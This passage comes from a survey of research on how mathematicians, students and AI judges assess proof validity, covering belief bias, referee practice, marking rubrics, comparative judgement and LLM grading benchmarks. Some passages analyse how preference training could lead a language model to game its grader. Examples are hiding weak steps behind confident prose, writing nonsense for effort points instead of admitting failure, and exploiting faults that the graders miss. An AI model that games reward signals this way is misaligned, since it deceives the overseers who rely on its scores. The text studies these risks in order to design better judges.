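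| Conclusion | Valid arguments accepted (α) | Invalid arguments accepted (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Believable | 89% | 71% |
| Unbelievable | 56% | 10% |

Believable conclusions made people accept both valid and invalid arguments more often, but the increase was larger for invalid ones. The gap between α and β was 46 percentage points for unbelievable conclusions and 18 for believable ones. By the earlier formula for comparing two arguments, 1/2 + (α − β)/2, a judge with these rates picks the valid argument 73% of the time when both conclusions are unbelievable and 59% of the time when both are believable. If the valid argument has an unbelievable conclusion and the invalid one has a believable conclusion, the judge picks the valid argument about 43% of the time, which is worse than chance.

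Researchers disagree about the cause. Evans and colleagues considered whether people accept believable conclusions without much thought and examine the logic only when a conclusion seems wrong. This would explain why β is so high for believable conclusions. But if nobody checked the arguments for those conclusions, people would accept valid and invalid ones equally often, and in fact they accepted the valid ones more often.

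They also considered the reverse order, in which people look at the logic first and rely on belief only when the premises neither prove nor rule out the conclusion. That fits the large effect of belief on invalid arguments, but it doesn't explain why belief also raised acceptance of valid ones from 56% to 89%. Oakhill, Johnson-Laird and Garnham (1989) proposed instead that people imagine one situation in which the premises hold, and look for a counterexample only if they dislike the conclusion it suggests.

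Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) questioned whether belief affects reasoning. They collected confidence ratings along with verdicts, and concluded that believable conclusions make people more willing to answer "valid" but no worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. People who are more lenient accept more arguments of both kinds, and the gap between the acceptance rates for valid arguments (α) and invalid ones (β) can shrink simply because α has little room to rise.

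The disagreement matters for preference training. If believing a theorem only makes judges more lenient, it should help two proofs of that theorem equally, and the effect should cancel out when a judge compares them directly. If belief stops judges from looking for faults, comparison won't help, because the judge never finds the fault that would distinguish the two proofs.

Studies of proof reading can't settle how much belief in the conclusion contributes, because they mostly use true theorems. Selden and Selden's students tried examples of the theorem before they judged any proofs, and √n obviously grows without limit. Students may have accepted the bad arguments because they believed the conclusions, because they couldn't find the faults, or both. Martin and Harel's figures are weak evidence that lack of skill matters more, since their future teachers accepted an incorrect deduction more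 often when the statement was unfamiliar. If belief were the main cause, they should have done so more often when the statement was familiar. But an unfamiliar statement may still be believable, and the two incorrect arguments may have differed in difficulty.

A direct test is harder to design for proofs than for syllogisms. A valid syllogism can have a false conclusion if one of its premises is false, but a false theorem has no valid proof from accepted facts, so an experiment comparing true and false theorems could not measure α for the false ones. An experimenter could instead use only true theorems, some that sound true and others that sound false but are equally difficult, and ask readers to judge valid and invalid proofs of both kinds.

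### Training readers

Selden and Selden came to think that instruction could work because their students made progress even though the study was not intended to teach them. They recommend practice on real student arguments and more attention to how a proof should begin and end. Some textbooks already ask students to grade flawed proofs. One such proof is meant to show that if m² is odd then m is odd, but it starts by assuming that m is odd. Selden and Selden point out that these exercises usually contain a single planted error, which makes them tidier than real student work.

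Other teaching has aimed at the habit of trusting examples. *Facilitating the Transition from Empirical Arguments to Proof* (Stylianides and Stylianides, 2009) describes lessons that help students see why examples can't establish a general claim, developed during a four-year project in a university mathematics course. Weber's mathematics students had mostly learned to reject arguments from examples already, and the lessons don't address faulty deductions.

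The inquiry-based students in Colorado did slightly better at judging validity than those from the ordinary course, and invalid arguments convinced them less often. This is weak evidence that the course was responsible, because the study had 24 volunteers and the differences were inconsistent across similar problems.

Self-explanation training has better experimental support, though for a different skill. In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (2014), Hodds, Alcock and Inglis gave students a short booklet on how to study a proof. It taught them to stop after each line, identify the main ideas and explain how the line followed from earlier ones or from what they already knew, and it distinguished this from rephrasing the line. Trained students gave better explanations and scored higher on a comprehension test than students without the training. Their eye movements also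 suggested that they engaged more with the proof. In a further experiment, the benefit to comprehension lasted beyond the day of the training.

These experiments measured how well students understood proofs, not whether they could tell valid proofs from invalid ones. The booklet's method resembles the search for warrants that Weber describes, so it might well lower β. A student who tries to explain why 3 divides n in The Gap may discover, as KC did, that no explanation is available. But a student who expects every line to have an explanation may supply one that the author never gave, and accept the argument more confidently than before.

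## How do mathematicians check a proof, and how far do they agree?

Mathematicians also supply reasons that an author left out, because a published proof with every step written down would be too long to read. They seem to search harder for those reasons than students do, and to test them more carefully. They reliably reject short arguments with a clear fault, but they often disagree about arguments that leave something out.

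### Checking one step

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, divide checking a step into three tasks. The reader has to notice that the step needs a warrant, infer which warrant the author had in mind, and decide whether that warrant is true.

Consider a flawed argument for a true theorem, that infinitely many primes are one more than a multiple of 4, as 5, 13 and 17 are. The author supposes that there are only finitely many such primes, multiplies them together and adds 4 to get a number a. The next line says that a leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. The author gives no reason, so the reader has to find one: each prime in the product leaves remainder 1, and so does any product of such numbers. Multiplying two of them confirms this:

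(4j + 1)(4k + 1) = 4(4jk + j + k) + 1

Adding 4 doesn't change the remainder, so the step is sound.

The author then states that every number that leaves remainder 1 has a prime factor that leaves remainder 1. None of the listed primes divides a, so this claim would give a contradiction. Here the warrant is stated, and the reader only has to test it. It holds for 5 but fails for 9, whose only prime factor is 3. The rest of the argument is correct, so a reader who accepts this line will accept the whole proof.

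A reader must also judge the argument as a whole. In *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Weber and Mejía-Ramos (2011) distinguish line-by-line reading from modular reading, in which the reader breaks the proof into large pieces and checks whether they fit together. The argument about primes has a sound structure and one false line, whereas The Converse, the student's proof of the wrong theorem, has a faulty structure.

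### Eight mathematicians thinking aloud

In 2008 Weber asked eight research mathematicians to think aloud while they judged arguments in number theory, a field none of them did research in. They began with the four student arguments from Selden and Selden's study. They then read up to four harder ones, including the argument about primes, as if a colleague had submitted them to a journal.

Seven of the eight mathematicians checked an argument's structure first. One saw that Errors Galore began with odd values of n² and looked ahead to check that it also covered even values. Another rejected The Converse at its second line, which assumes the conclusion. Strictly, such an assumption doesn't invalidate a proof if nothing later depends on it, but none of the mathematicians read on to check whether anything did.

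They then went through the lines. Between them they met 225 statements that they could have questioned. They accepted 122 at once without comment, rejected 20 and couldn't decide about 6. They had doubts about the other 77 but resolved them:

| How they settled the doubt | Cases |
|---|---|
| A short proof | 15 |
| An informal argument | 33 |
| Examples | 19 |
| Other ways | 10 |

One line of a proof was the claim that no perfect square leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. A mathematician proved this by squaring an odd number, 2k + 1, to get 4(k² + k) + 1, which leaves remainder 1. Another squared 5, 6, 7 and 8, found only remainders 0 and 1, also tried 24, and accepted the claim.

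In seven of the 19 cases, working through an example showed the mathematician why the statement held in general. In the other twelve, the examples were the only support. One mathematician accepted a claim about 3ᵃ + 1 for every even a after working out that 3² + 1 = 10.

Weber suggests that mathematicians may see how to turn checks of examples into proofs, or may settle for being fairly sure. Examples are a good test when counterexamples are common. Anyone who tries small numbers on the false line about primes soon finds the counterexample 9, and all eight mathematicians rejected that argument. But n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39 but not for n = 40, so a judge who relied on a few examples would accept the claim that it is always prime. Such a judge's β would be low for warrants that fail early and high for those that fail late.

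The eight mathematicians were unanimous on only two of the four student arguments, rejecting both Errors Galore and The Converse. Seven accepted the case proof, and one rejected it because of its awkward opening. Five rejected The Gap, two accepted it, and one couldn't decide without knowing what the student had been taught.

All eight agreed about the mathematics of The Gap and thought of the fact about primes that would complete it. They were unsure whether a student on an introductory course could use that fact without stating it. One reasoned that a teacher wouldn't set this exercise for a class that already knew the fact, so the student needed to justify the step.

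The eight mathematicians hesitated over the harder arguments but did not outright disagree. Four accepted a valid proof adapted from a journal, one called it probably valid and three couldn't decide. If they had been required to answer yes or no, some of the other four might have wrongly rejected it.

### Where readers look

Thinking aloud can change how people read, and they may not report everything they do. Inglis and Alcock avoided this problem by recording the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics undergraduates at Loughborough University. Each read six arguments on a screen, with no time limit, and judged each one valid or invalid. The table adds the verdicts of Weber's mathematicians:

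| Argument | Weber's mathematicians who accepted it (of 8) | Loughborough mathematicians (of 12) | Undergraduates (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors Galore | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| The Converse | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Primes | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Case proof | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| The Gap | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Integral of 1/x | not included | 6 | 11 |

The first three arguments contain clear mistakes. The Loughborough mathematicians accepted none of them, while the undergraduates accepted them 52% of the time. But the mathematicians accepted the case proof 58% of the time, slightly less often than the undergraduates (61%). If the case proof counts as valid, the gap between α and β is 0.58 for the mathematicians and 0.09 for the undergraduates, and the mathematicians' advantage comes entirely from rejecting bad arguments.

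A larger share of mathematicians than undergraduates accepted The Gap, although the difference could easily be chance. If it is real, a plausible explanation is that expertise makes readers more willing to accept an incomplete argument, because they can supply the missing fact themselves.

The mathematicians split six to six on the argument for the integral of 1/x. It starts from the usual rule for integrating other powers of x, lets the power tend to −1, and shows that the formula tends to ln x. One mathematician objected that the author hadn't defined e or the logarithm, so the reasoning might be circular. Another thought the argument was probably valid but relied on a lot of unstated calculus. The last line also assumes, correctly but without justification, that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit.

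The eye movements suggest that the mathematicians caught the clear mistakes by spending longer on the words, which carry most of the logic, and by moving between lines more often. Both groups took about the same time overall and spent roughly six minutes on formulae across the six arguments, but formulae took up 45% of the mathematicians' time and 55% of the undergraduates'. The mathematicians moved between lines about 79 times per argument, against 53 for the undergraduates, and most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines.

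Inglis and Alcock tested whether these readers were looking for warrants by counting how often the readers looked from a line to the one before and back again in the argument about primes. The mathematicians did this 14.9 more times where a step needed a warrant than where it didn't, and the undergraduates 5.0 more times. This fits the idea that the mathematicians worked harder at inferring warrants. But six of the line-to-line steps needed a warrant and only two didn't, so some of the difference may come from the mathematicians looking back more often everywhere. The undergraduates also looked back more where a step needed a warrant, so they may have noticed the need for one and given up too soon.

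### Do mathematicians skim first?

Several of the mathematicians in Weber's study said they skim a proof to get the big picture before checking the details. Inglis and Alcock found no sign of this. On average, their mathematicians first looked at the last line halfway through their reading time, far later than if they had skimmed the proof first.

Weber and Mejía-Ramos (2013) reanalysed the same recordings and concluded that mathematicians often do skim. They argued that averaging the data obscured differences between individual readings. By their count, half of the mathematicians had read the whole integral argument once within the first 30% of their time.

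Inglis and Alcock (2013), in *Skimming*, replied that one early glance at the last line doesn't show that someone has read everything above it. One mathematician's eyes landed there after 0.6% of the reading time and didn't return until 51%, reading more or less in order in between. A blink or a head movement can cause such a glance. Using each reader's full record, Inglis and Alcock estimated that the fastest first read-through took about 30% of the total time, which is too slow to call skimming.

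An earlier study used short proofs, which might not need skimming, so *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* (2018) used research papers. Ten mathematicians each read a paper of 4 to 53 pages that they had already planned to read, as if to summarise it for a database of reviews. None reached the last third of the paper in the first third of their reading time. In a survey by Mejía-Ramos and Weber, by contrast, 92% of mathematicians had agreed that they commonly skim a published proof before reading it line by line.

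The recordings are good evidence against a quick first pass, at least on a screen. The mathematicians in the survey may still be right about some things, because they may call an hour's reading a skim and go through the lines later, if at all. The recordings are also compatible with the structure checks that Weber observed, since a reader can recognise The Converse by comparing its first two lines with the theorem, without looking at the end. Still, anyone training another judge to check proofs as experts do should use observations of experts at work as well as their descriptions of how they check proofs.

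### Missed errors and different standards

Two mathematicians may disagree about a proof because one has missed a false step. They may also both notice that a step was left out, but disagree about whether the author needed to include it. Pointing out the problem to both of them should settle the first kind of disagreement, but not the second, which is about standards.

Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether an argument from undergraduate calculus was valid (*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, 2013). The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Those who rejected it were more confident, perhaps because they could point to a particular fault, while those who accepted it could only say that they hadn't found one.

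The researchers then showed those who had accepted the argument an objection that other mathematicians had raised. Most still accepted it, so overlooking the problem can't explain most of the disagreement. Pride may have stopped some from changing their minds, but the difference between pure and applied mathematicians also suggests that standards vary.

Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found more agreement. They asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof. The mathematicians split over an argument based on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but they regarded both as unusual and knew that colleagues might disagree. They strongly agreed that typical proofs using standard methods were valid.

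These results are compatible. Weber and Czocher show that mathematicians broadly agree about which ordinary methods of proof are legitimate. The study using the calculus argument tested only whether mathematicians thought that one argument contained enough detail. Researchers who select contestable arguments will find more disagreement than those who select typical proofs, and neither selection shows how often mathematicians disagree in ordinary work.

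Mathematicians also disagree about how careful a proof is when its validity isn't in question. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014), 112 mathematicians rated how well adjectives such as "rigorous" and "meticulous" described a published geometry proof. The researchers used these ratings to sort them into three groups. One group of 51 found the proof precise, while the other two, totaling 61, rated it low on precision.

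Mathematicians may agree more when they compare proofs than when they judge each one separately. In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021), 38 mathematicians compared several proofs of the same statement and agreed very closely about which explained it better. A strict reader and a lenient one can rank two proofs in the same order even if they have different standards for an acceptable proof. But these mathematicians were judging explanation, so the finding doesn't show that they would agree as closely about validity.

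### How journal referees read

Unlike the mathematicians in these experiments, who read short arguments by strangers, journal referees read long ones, usually know who wrote them and have limited time. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 87 journal editors and 8 people who worked for publishers, and collected about 100 referees' reports on the correctness of papers.

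A journal usually asks only one referee to check the proofs, because the work is slow. The interviewees typically spent eight to ten hours on a paper, and some had spent weeks. Few tried to check every line. They looked for the places where the main difficulty had to be, which led one to open a 70-page paper at page 37. They also looked closely at results that seemed too strong for the methods, and at places where the writing suddenly became less detailed. They often passed over whatever seemed plausible. One referee found the first part of a paper excellent and "simply believed the second part because it was very plausible".

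These accounts may be no more accurate than what mathematicians say about skimming. The written reports partly support them, since some referees admitted they hadn't checked everything.

Referees find gaps more often than outright mistakes, which are rare. A gap is a place where the referee can't see how one line leads to the next, and the author can usually fill it. When Andrew Wiles submitted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the referee Nick Katz sent a stream of questions, which Wiles answered easily until one exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had missed it when he listened to Wiles lecture on the proof. Once they had found the flaw, they didn't disagree about what a proof requires.

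Other gaps stay in dispute. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees had spent several weeks studying a paper with a colleague. They didn't believe the proof but couldn't find a mistake in it. A judge in this position can't honestly call the argument valid or invalid.

Referees also tend to check newcomers' proofs more thoroughly than those of mathematicians whose earlier work has held up, although they trust an established author less outside the author's own field. Similarly, four of Weber's eight mathematicians said they would be more inclined to assume a doubtful step was wrong if a student had written it. One mathematician tries to understand a colleague's strange step, but said of a student's, "I usually just assume its nonsense".

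Judging a doubtful step by the author's record is a sensible way to save time if the record predicts whether the step is right. It raises β for trusted authors, because more of their errors get through, and lowers α for students, because referees are less patient with their valid but clumsy steps. A language model fits neither role, because it can write as fluently as an expert and still make a student's mistake. Preference training may also weaken the cues referees rely on. For example, if a drop in detail makes referees suspicious, a model rewarded for their approval may learn to write the weak step as fully and confidently as the rest.

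In June 2026, 30 mathematicians met for two days to grade AI solutions to ten research problems, with two or three referees per problem (Moskowitz, 2026, *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*). Some of the correct solutions were so awkward that they took hours to decipher. Others had plenty of citations for routine steps but less detail on the hardest parts. The organisers named the difficulty of checking the solutions as one of their main findings.

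### Expert verdicts as a standard for other judges

Researchers usually measure an AI judge's α and β by comparing its verdicts with those of experts. This works well for clear mistakes in short arguments, where all 20 mathematicians in the two studies gave the same verdict every time, but less well for incomplete arguments. On the six arguments that the Loughborough mathematicians read, a judge that always gave the majority verdict would agree with a randomly chosen one of them only 78% of the time, and two of them chosen at random would agree with each other 73% of the time. Researchers would therefore learn little about a judge's faults from a score of 75% against one expert's verdicts on such arguments.

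Errors that the experts miss cause a different problem. Suppose a test contains 50 valid and 50 invalid proofs, and the expert accepts all the valid ones and five invalid ones with subtle faults. A perfect judge rejects those five, so it accepts only 50 of the 55 proofs the expert accepted, and its measured α is 0.91. A judge that misses the same five faults but is otherwise correct gets a perfect score. Training on the expert's verdicts would then reward the model for writing proofs with such faults.

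Adding experts can help catch errors that one reader would miss, if they read independently and tend to miss different things. A majority vote helps less when experts apply different standards, because it hides the disagreement and makes the verdict depend on who votes. In the study of 109 mathematicians, a panel of applied mathematicians would have been more likely to accept the calculus argument than a panel of pure mathematicians.

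For The Gap, it would help more to tell the experts what the student may assume, so that they all answer the same question. Weber's mathematicians asked for this information. Recording why an expert rejected a proof would also show whether they had found a false step, a missing justification or merely poor writing. A researcher could then count accepting a false step as a definite error and report disputed omissions separately. Experts who can't decide should be able to say so, because forcing a verdict would put a guess into the answer key.

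## What do marks and rubrics in mathematics assessment reward?

Teachers usually have to give a student's proof a mark as well as decide whether it is valid. Many use a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. An invalid proof can earn most of the points, and a valid one can lose some, depending on what the rubric rewards.

### What The Gap would earn

Mathematicians disagreed about The Gap mainly because they didn't know whether the student could rely on the fact about primes that would justify its jump from n·n = 3x to "3 divides n". One of Weber's mathematicians, who called it invalid, said that it could be salvaged and wouldn't get full credit, which leaves open how much it would get. Under seven common designs, the marks would be roughly these:

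| Design | If the student had to prove the missing step | If the student could have cited the fact about primes |
|---|---|---|
| Points for each step | 25% | 83% |
| Six equal categories, mostly presentation | 83% | 92% |
| Half the marks for mathematical content | 50% | 63–88% |
| Equal marks for correctness and style | 50% | 67% |
| A single overall level, 0–5 | 40–60% | 80% |
| Olympiad scale, 0–7 | 0% | 86% |
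| Pass or revise | Revise | Pass |

The step-by-step figures follow the rules in *How Are Proofs Graded?*, Criley's page for students at Illinois Wesleyan University. Criley deletes wrong or unnecessary steps, completes the proof in as few steps as possible, and awards the proportion that the student contributed. A necessary step with a wrong justification still earns at least half credit. If the class may cite the fact about primes, the repaired proof has three steps (n² = 3x, n·n = 3x, 3 divides n). Only the last needs a new justification, so the student gets at least 2.5 out of 3. Otherwise the marker must add the case proof, making about six steps, of which the student contributed only the first and half of the last.

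The next two rows come from one introductory course, SUNY Geneseo's *ProofSpace* (2019). In the early units, which emphasise writing, markers give up to 2 points each for set-up, proof technique, correctness, relevance, conclusion and format. If the student copied out the theorem first, The Gap could get full marks in every category except correctness. That category covers "terms and computations", which are also correct in The Gap, so a marker who read the rubric literally could give 12 out of 12. A marker who counted the missing step as a major mistake would take off 2 points.

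The valid case proof might score no higher than 10. It leaves the assumption that n² is a multiple of 3 unstated, and it ends at "we have a contradiction" without returning to n. It could lose one point for technique and another for the conclusion.

SUNY Geneseo's rubric for later units assigns 4 of its 8 points to mathematical content and gives none of those 4 to a proof with significant errors. The Gap therefore gets 4 points, while the case proof should get 7 or 8.

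UMass Lowell's *Proof Evaluation Rubric* (2021) scores correctness and style separately, each from 0 to 3. An argument whose approach needs new ideas gets 1 for correctness and "does not qualify as mathematical proof". The Gap's single jump would probably limit its style mark to 2. Adding the 1 for correctness would give a respectable 3 out of 6, which hides the judgment that the argument isn't a proof.

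A marker who gives a single overall level has to choose the description that fits best. In Wilkes University's *Problem Set Grading Rubric* (2021), level 3 is for a proof with the right hypothesis and conclusion but a major element missing, and level 2 is for one with flaws that invalidate it. Both descriptions fit The Gap. A marker who saw only an uncited fact could choose level 4, which is for minor errors.

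Leading competitions use a 0–7 scale with a marking scheme for each problem. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) adopts this scale, with schemes that add points at checkpoints and limit the total for faults such as a missing justification. A hypothetical scheme for this theorem might give 2 points for splitting the non-multiples of 3 into two cases, 2 for working out the square in each case and 1 for the conclusion the squares support. The Gap contains none of these steps. If the setter accepted the fact about primes, the student might lose only 1 point for not naming it.

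Pass-or-revise grading has no partial credit, but here too a pass doesn't guarantee validity. Talbert, in *Specs grading with the EMRF rubric, part 2*, uses four grades: exemplary, meets expectations, needs revision and fragmentary. The first two pass, and students can try again. In one task, students outlined an induction proof that every integer above 1 has a prime factor. A student whose outline assumed the conclusion had to revise it, and The Gap would presumably need revision too, because its missing step amounts to the theorem. But Talbert passed another student who started from 1 and called it prime, because the rest of the outline showed an understanding of induction and a written comment could correct the error.

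### How professors assign points

Even without a rubric, markers share some priorities but don't always give similar marks. Moore (2016), in *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, asked four professors to mark six undergraduate proofs, and later a seventh, out of 10. On five of the seven, their marks varied by at least 3 points. The professors had to judge how serious each error was and what thinking had led the student to it.

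The professors agreed that logical correctness, clarity, fluency and evidence of understanding mattered most, and they gave little weight to notation, layout, grammar and punctuation. Four markers are too few to establish a typical spread. But a spread of 3 points out of 10 is larger than the whole penalty for The Gap's missing step, which is equivalent to 1.7 points out of 10 under Geneseo's first rubric. If different people mark two proofs, the higher mark may therefore go to the proof with the more generous marker.

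Marks can also vary when nobody disputes the mathematics. In *How mathematicians assign points to student proofs* (Miller, Infante and Weber, 2018), nine mathematicians at one American university read a complete and an abbreviated proof of each of three theorems. The abbreviated versions left out details, such as what a new variable stood for, but contained no large logical jumps. The mathematicians often gave a proof full marks when it was attributed to an instructor but a different mark when it was attributed to a student.

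In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) reanalysed the interviews to find out why. The interviewer first presented each abbreviated proof as part of a colleague's lecture, then said that a student had written it. Most of the mathematicians accepted the proof from a colleague but were more critical when told it was a student's. One admitted reading the colleague's version on the assumption that it would be "correct and good". Another thought it was good for a lecturer to leave a gap, because students would have to work out why the step holds.

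All nine were told first that a colleague had written the proof, so some of the extra criticism in the student condition may have come from reading it a second time. The interviewer also asked for points only in the student condition, and people who are asked for a mark tend to look for deductions. A student, unlike a lecturer, also has to demonstrate understanding. The experiment shows that standards of detail depend on the supposed author, but the proofs had no false steps, so it doesn't show that a trusted name makes readers miss them.

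The mathematicians' other comments show that marks can depend on more than a proof's validity. One would take about 10% off a correct, well-presented proof that could be more elegant. Another accepted "serious gaps" in a senior course if the student was using the right concept and going in the right direction. Three marked exams more leniently than homework because exam candidates have little time. If such marks were used as a reward, an incomplete proof could earn the maximum and a valid one could earn less, depending on the course the marker had in mind.

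### Comparing scripts instead of marking them

In comparative judgement, judges see two scripts at a time and choose the better one instead of assigning points. Software then calculates a score for each script from all the choices, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as preference training.

The Gap's score would depend on the other scripts. If judges accepted each argument as often as the Loughborough mathematicians did, the earlier formula for comparing two arguments implies that they would prefer the case proof to The Gap 58% of the time, and The Gap to Errors Galore 71% of the time. If every other student wrote something like Errors Galore, The Gap would rank first.

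Davies, Alcock and Jones (2019), in *What do mathematicians mean by proof?*, tested the method on short texts about proof. They asked 130 undergraduates and 45 mathematicians to explain in at most 40 words what mathematicians mean by proof. Another 29 mathematicians compared the answers in pairs, as did 10 people who hadn't studied mathematics beyond the age of 16:

| | Mathematicians | Non-experts |
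|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,941 | 1,740 |
| Median time per comparison | 10.6 seconds | 14.9 seconds |
| Scale separation reliability | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Correlation between two halves of the group | 0.68 | 0.39 |

Scale separation reliability estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences in how the judges regard the scripts, rather than noise from too few comparisons. For the last row, the researchers split the judges randomly into two halves, calculated scores from each half and correlated them. They repeated this 100 times and took the median correlation.

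The mathematicians agreed well by both measures without using a rubric. The average answer from a mathematician scored 1.66 higher than the average student's, which gives it an 84% chance of being judged better when the two are compared.

But high agreement doesn't show that judges can detect invalid arguments. If every judge preferred the tidier of two proofs, the scores would be highly reliable but could still be unrelated to validity. Davies, Alcock and Jones brought in the non-experts to rule out the possibility that judges were responding to surface features such as good prose. The two groups' scores correlated at 0.54, compared with 0.68 between halves of the expert group, and the researchers concluded that the experts were judging mathematical content.

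The case is weaker than those two figures suggest, because noise in the non-experts' scores would lower the correlation even if both groups had the same taste. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

0.54 / √(0.83 × 0.66) ≈ 0.73

People with little mathematical education seem to have ranked the answers in much the same order as the experts. Some of the experts' agreement may well reflect qualities that anyone can see, such as clear writing, but not all of it does, since 0.73 is well short of 1. The strongest single predictor of a high expert score was a reference to argument or a chain of reasoning.

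None of the scripts was a proof, so the study couldn't test whether the judges would notice an invalid step. Ten seconds may be enough to compare two 40-word answers, but a judge can't check the steps of two proofs in that time. The mathematicians in Weber's study took between 5 and 20 minutes to check four short student arguments.

In *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, Davies (2020) had mathematicians compare summaries of a proof. They most valued references to the method and to the key mathematical objects. The scores were related to how well the writers understood that proof, though not to broader measures of mathematical performance. The result is useful for measuring comprehension, but a writer can name the method and the objects in an invalid argument. Davies lists how the judges make their decisions as an open question. To find out whether judges detect invalidity, researchers would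 need to include proofs with known faults and see where those proofs rank.

Comparison does at least prevent a proof from beating another just because it had a more generous marker, since the same judge reads both.

### Choices that raise or lower an invalid proof's mark

Five choices in a rubric have the most effect on how an invalid argument is scored. The simplest is whether to give credit for effort. Wilkes University gives 1 point out of 5 for an attempt that is "completely illogical" and 0 if the student submits nothing. This does little harm in a classroom, but GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, could turn it into a strong incentive to write nonsense rather than admit failure. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, and 12 of its 16 attempts are nonsense that earns 1 point, while the other 4 admit failure and earn 0. The nonsense gets an advantage of +0.58 and the admissions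 get −1.73. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages would be the same if the nonsense had earned all 5 points.

A cap on the mark for a fatal gap has a larger effect than a deduction. Take a marker who notices 70% of fatal gaps but also wrongly sees one in 10% of valid proofs, and compare a tidy invalid proof with a valid one that loses 2 of its 12 points for clumsiness:

| Rule for a fatal gap | Average mark, tidy invalid proof | Average mark, clumsy valid proof |
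|---|---|---|
| Deduct 2 points | 10.6 | 9.8 |
| No more than 4 points in total | 6.4 | 9.4 |

Only the cap ranks the valid proof higher on average. It also increases the marks a valid proof loses when it is wrongly rejected, since the score drops from 10 to 4 if the marker imagines a gap.

Points for presentation are legitimate because unclear writing can prevent a marker from checking the mathematics, a concern that appears at every level of UMass Lowell's style scale. They become a problem when readability replaces checking. A tentative scheme for a Georgia Tech course, meant to fall between a completion check and a careful reading, gives 10 out of 10 to an easily readable solution that appears entirely correct to the grader. Under this scheme, a grader who read The Gap quickly could give it full marks.

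Markers also have to decide how to grade correct work that follows an error. One of Talbert's students made a serious algebra mistake early on, carried out the rest of the procedure correctly and asked for a passing grade. Talbert refused because the standards for that problem required the right answer. Many teachers would be more generous, to avoid penalising the same mistake twice.

Giving credit for work that follows correctly from an error works badly for proofs. A marker who accepted the unjustified step in The Converse and marked the rest as if that step were valid would give most of the points to a proof of the wrong theorem. A false step often makes the remaining steps easier, and a model trained on such marks could learn that one false step loses few points.

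Finally, a rubric can list likely errors in advance. Geneseo's first rubric mentions only "major mathematical mistakes", so each marker has to find the mistake and decide how serious it is. A more specific rubric could limit the mark to 1 if the student goes from n·n = 3x to "3 divides n" without giving a reason. This could help markers notice the fault and make them more likely to agree on the mark. Ma and colleagues used a separate scheme for each problem because they consider partial credit highly subjective without one. But a scheme can list only foreseeable errors, and a model in training may produce others.

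### What partial credit is for

Teachers use marks to measure what students have learned, help them find their misconceptions and motivate them, according to a University of Virginia course page. Partial credit serves all three purposes. A student who set up the right assumption and missed one step knows more than a student who wrote nothing. Giving both zero would hide that difference and might discourage the first student.

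In this case the marker is assessing the student and uses the proof only as evidence of what the student understands. One mathematician interviewed by Davies, Miller and Infante wasn't bothered by a jump from "n² is even" to "n is even", reasoning that nobody would write those lines without understanding them. That inference may be reasonable for a student in an introductory course, but it is much weaker for a language model, which was trained on many proofs containing the same jump and can reproduce it whether or not it can justify the step.

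Students can also exploit the inference. Selden and Selden suggest that the student who wrote Errors Galore may have been imitating a proof about multiples of 2, hoping for partial credit. A teacher who suspects this can ask the student to explain a line, or write a comment and request another draft. Talbert values revision for this reason, and Davies, Miller and Infante cite research in which students paid more attention to feedback when it came without points.

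In the training methods described earlier, the model receives only a score. If it gets 4 out of 8 for The Gap while its other attempts average 2, training makes the whole text more likely, including the unjustified line. A good student who got the same mark with the comment "why does this follow?" would learn to justify the step.

Partial credit can be useful in training. When none of a model's attempts at a hard problem is valid, all-or-nothing marking provides no training signal, but points for sound progress would. Squaring 3k + 1 correctly and finding the remainder deserves a point because it is a valid part of a correct proof. Half credit for an unexplained "3 divides n" would reward the model for writing the conclusion without the reason.

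## How well do AI judges detect invalid proofs?

A marking scheme can penalise a fatal gap only if the marker, which in training is usually a language model, finds it. Researchers who have compared these models with experts find that most models accept nearly all valid proofs (high α). The share of invalid proofs they accept, β, ranges from a few per cent to about 75%, depending on the model, the proofs and the instructions.

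### Agreement on competition proofs

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, collected 5,062 proofs that six language models had written for 1,010 problems, mostly from school competitions. Thirteen people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, or come close to selection for it, marked each proof as correct or incorrect. Two of them marked about a tenth of the proofs independently and agreed on 90.4%. If each marker errs with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

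(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, so p ≈ 0.05

Most disagreements arose because one marker had overlooked an error, whereas overlooked errors explained little of the disagreement among the 109 mathematicians who judged the calculus argument. Dekoninck and colleagues had given their markers written guidelines on which omissions to tolerate, and these probably prevented many disputes about standards.

AI judges then graded 292 of the proofs, 36% of which were valid. GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of the proofs, and on 90.8% when the majority verdict of five attempts was used. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched it on 85.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 70.6%. GPT-4.1 matched it on 61.4%, which is worse than the 64% a judge would get by rejecting every proof.

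The 90.4% agreement between human markers is a fair comparison for these figures, because both measure how often two fallible verdicts match. If 5% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect judge would match only 95% of them. GPT-5's error rate for a single verdict would then be about 6%, close to a human marker's, assuming its mistakes are unrelated to the markers'. If both tend to miss the same subtle faults, its true error rate is higher.

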